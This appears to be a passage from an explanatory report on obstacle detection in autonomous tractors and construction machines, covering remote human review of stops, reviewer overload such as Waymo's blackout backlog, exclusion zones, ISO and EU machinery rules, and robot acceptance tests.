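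In 2022, Vision Systems Design reported that the tractor restarted only if all the reviewers independently agreed that the stop was a false positive. If there are three reviewers, each wrongly clears one real obstacle in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly clear the same obstacle only once in a million. But they look at the same pictures, so if stubble hides a calf in one case out of 1,000, all three will probably miss it, and adding a fourth reviewer won't help. Requiring agreement also sends more harmless cases to the farmer. If each of the three independently objects to 5% of them, the farmer gets about 14%.

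By January 2026, the response depended on what had stopped the tractor. The table follows Zima's description.

| Cause of the stop | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Dust | The tractor restarts by itself when the dust clears |
| Water | The tractor stops, or may try to drive around it |
| An object it can't drive over | Staff at Blue River, Deere's subsidiary, receive five pictures and either send the tractor around the object or call the operator |
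| A person or vehicle | An operator has to return to the field |

The accounts differ on who decides what the tractor does about an object. Zima says that Blue River gives the go-ahead, but Kramer, summarising in the same conversation, says the farmer decides by phone. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) also reports that farmers can tell the tractor to go around an obstacle, and John Deere offers them alerts and live video. Perhaps Blue River's staff handle most cases and the farmer can decide the rest. None of these accounts mentions SparkAI or says whether several reviewers still have to agree.

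Zima doesn't mention birds. If the software still has its "floaters" class, a recognised bird shouldn't stop the tractor. If the software doesn't recognise the bird, Blue River presumably receives five pictures of it. Steering the tractor around the bird would leave a patch of soil untilled, even though the bird would probably have left by then.

It is sensible to require an operator to return to the tractor when it stops for a person, because this prevents a remote reviewer from restarting it while someone is standing beside it. But the rule applies only if the software or a reviewer recognises the person. If both mistake a farmworker in a brown coat for a tree stump, the tractor may drive around the worker while towing a wide tillage tool.

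The tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of the camera view. Reviewers can't do much about this, since their pictures show only dust. If the wind is behind the tractor, the dust stays in front, and the tractor stops and restarts repeatedly until the farmer changes its heading or drives it manually. Even so, the system has improved. In autumn 2025, RDO's customers ran seven tractors over roughly 70 days, and on almost half of those days the runtime was more than five hours. Zima doesn't say whether those hours are for one tractor or all seven.

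Remote staff at Carbon Robotics monitor the tractors continuously, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*, which gives a coyote and an irrigation pipe as examples of obstacles. A person watching continuously might notice something the tractor missed. But it is hard to watch several machines at once, as the trainee at Wilpinjong was doing when a dozer hit an excavator.

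### Overloaded and mistaken reviewers

The best example of overloaded human review comes from robotaxis. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent a request for human confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

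Companies should choose the number of reviewers based on the worst hour rather than the average, since the same weather can stop a whole fleet at once. Suppose a team of reviewers handles one stop at a time and takes 23 seconds on each, so it can clear 156 an hour. If 100 machines each stop once an hour, the team can easily keep up. If a windy afternoon raises this to three stops each, 300 requests arrive in an hour and 144 are still waiting at the end of it. The last one will wait about 55 minutes.

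Stopped machines can also trap each other. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the power cut, and notes that staff may need to move particular cars first to clear the rest. That is difficult if the system treats every request separately. The same could happen on a single-lane haul road, where the third truck in a queue can't move, even if staff clear it to proceed, until the first one does.

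No company seems to have published how often its reviewers wrongly clear a real obstacle. In one case at Jimblebar, technicians who saw nothing on their screens overrode a correct stop, and the truck reversed over a bank of earth. Reviewers who have just cleared 200 pictures of pigeons may be less careful with the next one. A company could measure its reviewers' error rate by mixing pictures of known obstacles into the queue, as airports do with images of weapons at X-ray machines. Answers from ordinary reviews can also be used to train the detector, but a wrong answer may teach it to repeat the mistake.

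Remote review works only after the machine has stopped. Researchers at Tampere University report that many safety standards don't account for how hard it is for a person to intervene in a fast-moving situation. They propose a separate monitor that would stop a machine within half a second of detecting danger, but so far it is only a design.

### Exclusion zones and the hazards they leave

If nobody is allowed near a machine, its perception system has fewer people to detect. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* describes several kinds of geofence for autonomous haulers. Some surround each vehicle, and others apply only at certain times, for example to stop the vehicles during a site visit. According to Kramer's interview, the app for Deere's tractor offers to start autonomous driving only when the user is about 150 feet (46 metres) away, and the tractor then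 sounds its horn and flashes its lights.

A geofence like Crewline's keeps the roller inside its zone but doesn't keep people out. Keeping them out takes fences, gates, guards or tracking devices, and none is completely reliable. A surveyor may climb over a barrier to save time, and site rules don't stop birds, dogs or rolling rocks. If the machine has little or no obstacle detection because the zone is supposed to be empty, anyone who enters may have no other protection.

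Inside the zone, machines can still hit each other, and mechanics have to go in to refuel or repair them. Restarting is particularly dangerous. For the two operators in Western Australia, removing a safety zone from the control system set their trucks moving. Staff should confirm that everyone has left before the machines can move again, rather than relying on the software to infer it.

The boundary can also be wrong. RDO has staff drive around each field to record its edge, because satellite images aren't accurate enough to show which side of a fence post the tractor will pass. On a building site, an open trench dug during the day can make the boundary out of date, and someone then has to redraw it unless the perception system can detect holes reliably.

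Large zones also need space that some sites don't have. A mine can close a whole pit to people on foot, but a contractor widening a street may have only a few metres between the roller and the pavement. Working without barriers, as Bedrock's excavators do, saves this space but relies on perception.

### What the ISO standards require

ISO 17757 is the main standard for driverless construction machines. It sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, and for their supporting systems and infrastructure. The current edition is the second, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) is newer but only defines terms for levels of automation.

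The first edition of ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017, replaced in 2019), lists four kinds of perception failure: detecting an object late or not at all, detecting one that doesn't exist, putting an object in the wrong place, and misclassifying it. A dust cloud reported as a rock is a false detection, so nuisance stops fall within the safety standard's scope. The edition also has clauses on stopping all machines at once, controlling access to the operating zone and recording incidents.

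ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO 18497-2, 2024) acknowledges that no sensor works perfectly in all conditions. It requires designers to prevent missed and late detections, misclassification and location errors. The standard lists dust, glare, camouflage, small size and objects that move too fast among the typical causes of missed detections. It has no specific entry for unfamiliar objects, but a tumbleweed would probably come under models that interpret real conditions inadequately, for example because of their training.

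The standard also requires manufacturers to restrict adjustments to obstacle protection outside the limits they have set. This would prevent some of the loosening of settings that repeated stops encourage, but the foreman can still choose a 2-metre zone if the manufacturer allows any zone from 2 to 5 metres.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *Unsettled Topics in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Agricultural Vehicles*, an SAE report (Moorehead, 2021), lists standards among the unsettled questions of obstacle detection. The 2024 standard has settled the vocabulary and the main principles, but the question of how well a machine should detect things it has never encountered is still open.

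### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes binding on January 20, 2027, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the date as January 14 and notes that tractors come under a separate regulation that doesn't address autonomy. The new rules therefore matter more for an autonomous roller than for Deere's tractor.

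Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, carry devices intended to detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk, or do both. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate. A dog is covered as a domestic animal, and a moose would count as an obstacle if hitting it could endanger people or the machine's safe operation. A nesting lapwing would rarely count, although other laws may protect the nest.

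The rules on supervision deal more directly with unforeseen conditions. They require the machine to alert its supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, and the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its movement and working area directly or indirectly. A reviewer looking at five still pictures might not meet that requirement, but one watching live video probably could. It is also unclear whether the supervisor could order a roller to drive around an object, unless the roller chose its own path and the order counted as a start.

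The machine must also perform its safety functions itself, even when following a remote order. A reviewer who mistakes a worker for a shadow should therefore not be able to make the roller drive over the worker, provided the roller's own sensors still detect the worker after the restart. For lifting, the regulation requires that loads can't fall freely or creep dangerously when the operator stops work. This partly addresses the pipe above the trench, though the pipe could stay safely attached and still block the workers' way out.

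Gowling WLG expects any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions to need certification by an outside body. The categories it quotes cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer might argue that they exclude a detector that doesn't change after training. Whether that argument succeeds will affect most object detectors on autonomous construction machines.

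The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for machinery, including some on training data, but a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these products need to follow only the rules for their own sector, which must provide equivalent protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations yet, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. It gives the example of a forklift that fails to brake for a person and keeps no record of why. The concern seems justified for construction too, since investigators need such records to determine whether a sensor was faulty or the system failed to recognise an unfamiliar object.

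Rules outside Europe vary by place. Zima says Deere sells its autonomous tillage system in 47 US states but not in California, which requires farm vehicles to have an operator on board.

### The Lincoln test and other acceptance tests

*Safety* (2025), from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) and hosted by the University of Lincoln, describes a British test for small farm robots. In each run, a robot drives at 0.5 to 1 metre per second along a straight path 10 to 20 metres long with one obstacle. The obstacle is a standing adult dummy, a dummy on a moving platform, a trolley about a metre high, or cardboard boxes. Moving obstacles enter the path five seconds before the robot arrives.

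To pass, the robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of runs, react within half a second, keep at least 30 centimetres away and have no collisions. Testers repeat each trial at least five times, but five runs are too few to establish a 95% detection rate. A robot that detects an obstacle only 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of detecting it in all five. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95% would take 59 runs without a miss.

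The test conditions are also mild, with firm, dry ground, temperatures between 10 and 30°C and, for camera systems, light of 100 to 1,000 lux. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux. The test is for robots with a footprint of less than 2 square metres, so a roller would need a different test. Testers record false detections, but the pass criteria set no limit on them.

Piovaccari and colleagues describe two other sets of tests. The Japanese research organisation NARO places standard obstacles in front of and behind a tractor, which must warn people nearby and stop without touching the obstacles. An optional test checks that the tractor won't start moving when a person or obstacle is in the hazard zone. This test would be especially useful on building sites, where people stand close to parked machines.

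The French ARPA tests are harder. They include a heated child dummy that stands or lies in the field, and a chamber that produces fog and rain. The dummy is harder to detect when lying down, so these tests cover a familiar object in an unusual position as well as degraded sensing. But the robot is stationary in the fog and rain tests, so they can't show whether it would stop in time.

None of these descriptions includes an animal or a deliberately unfamiliar object. The standard obstacle in the Japanese and French tests represents a seated person. It might be unfamiliar to a detector the first time, but manufacturers know what it looks like and can train their software on it. The French fog and rain tests begin with a run without the obstacle, which could reveal false positives caused by the weather. A similar run in blowing dust, with a few decoy birds, would cost little to add to tests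 of construction machines.
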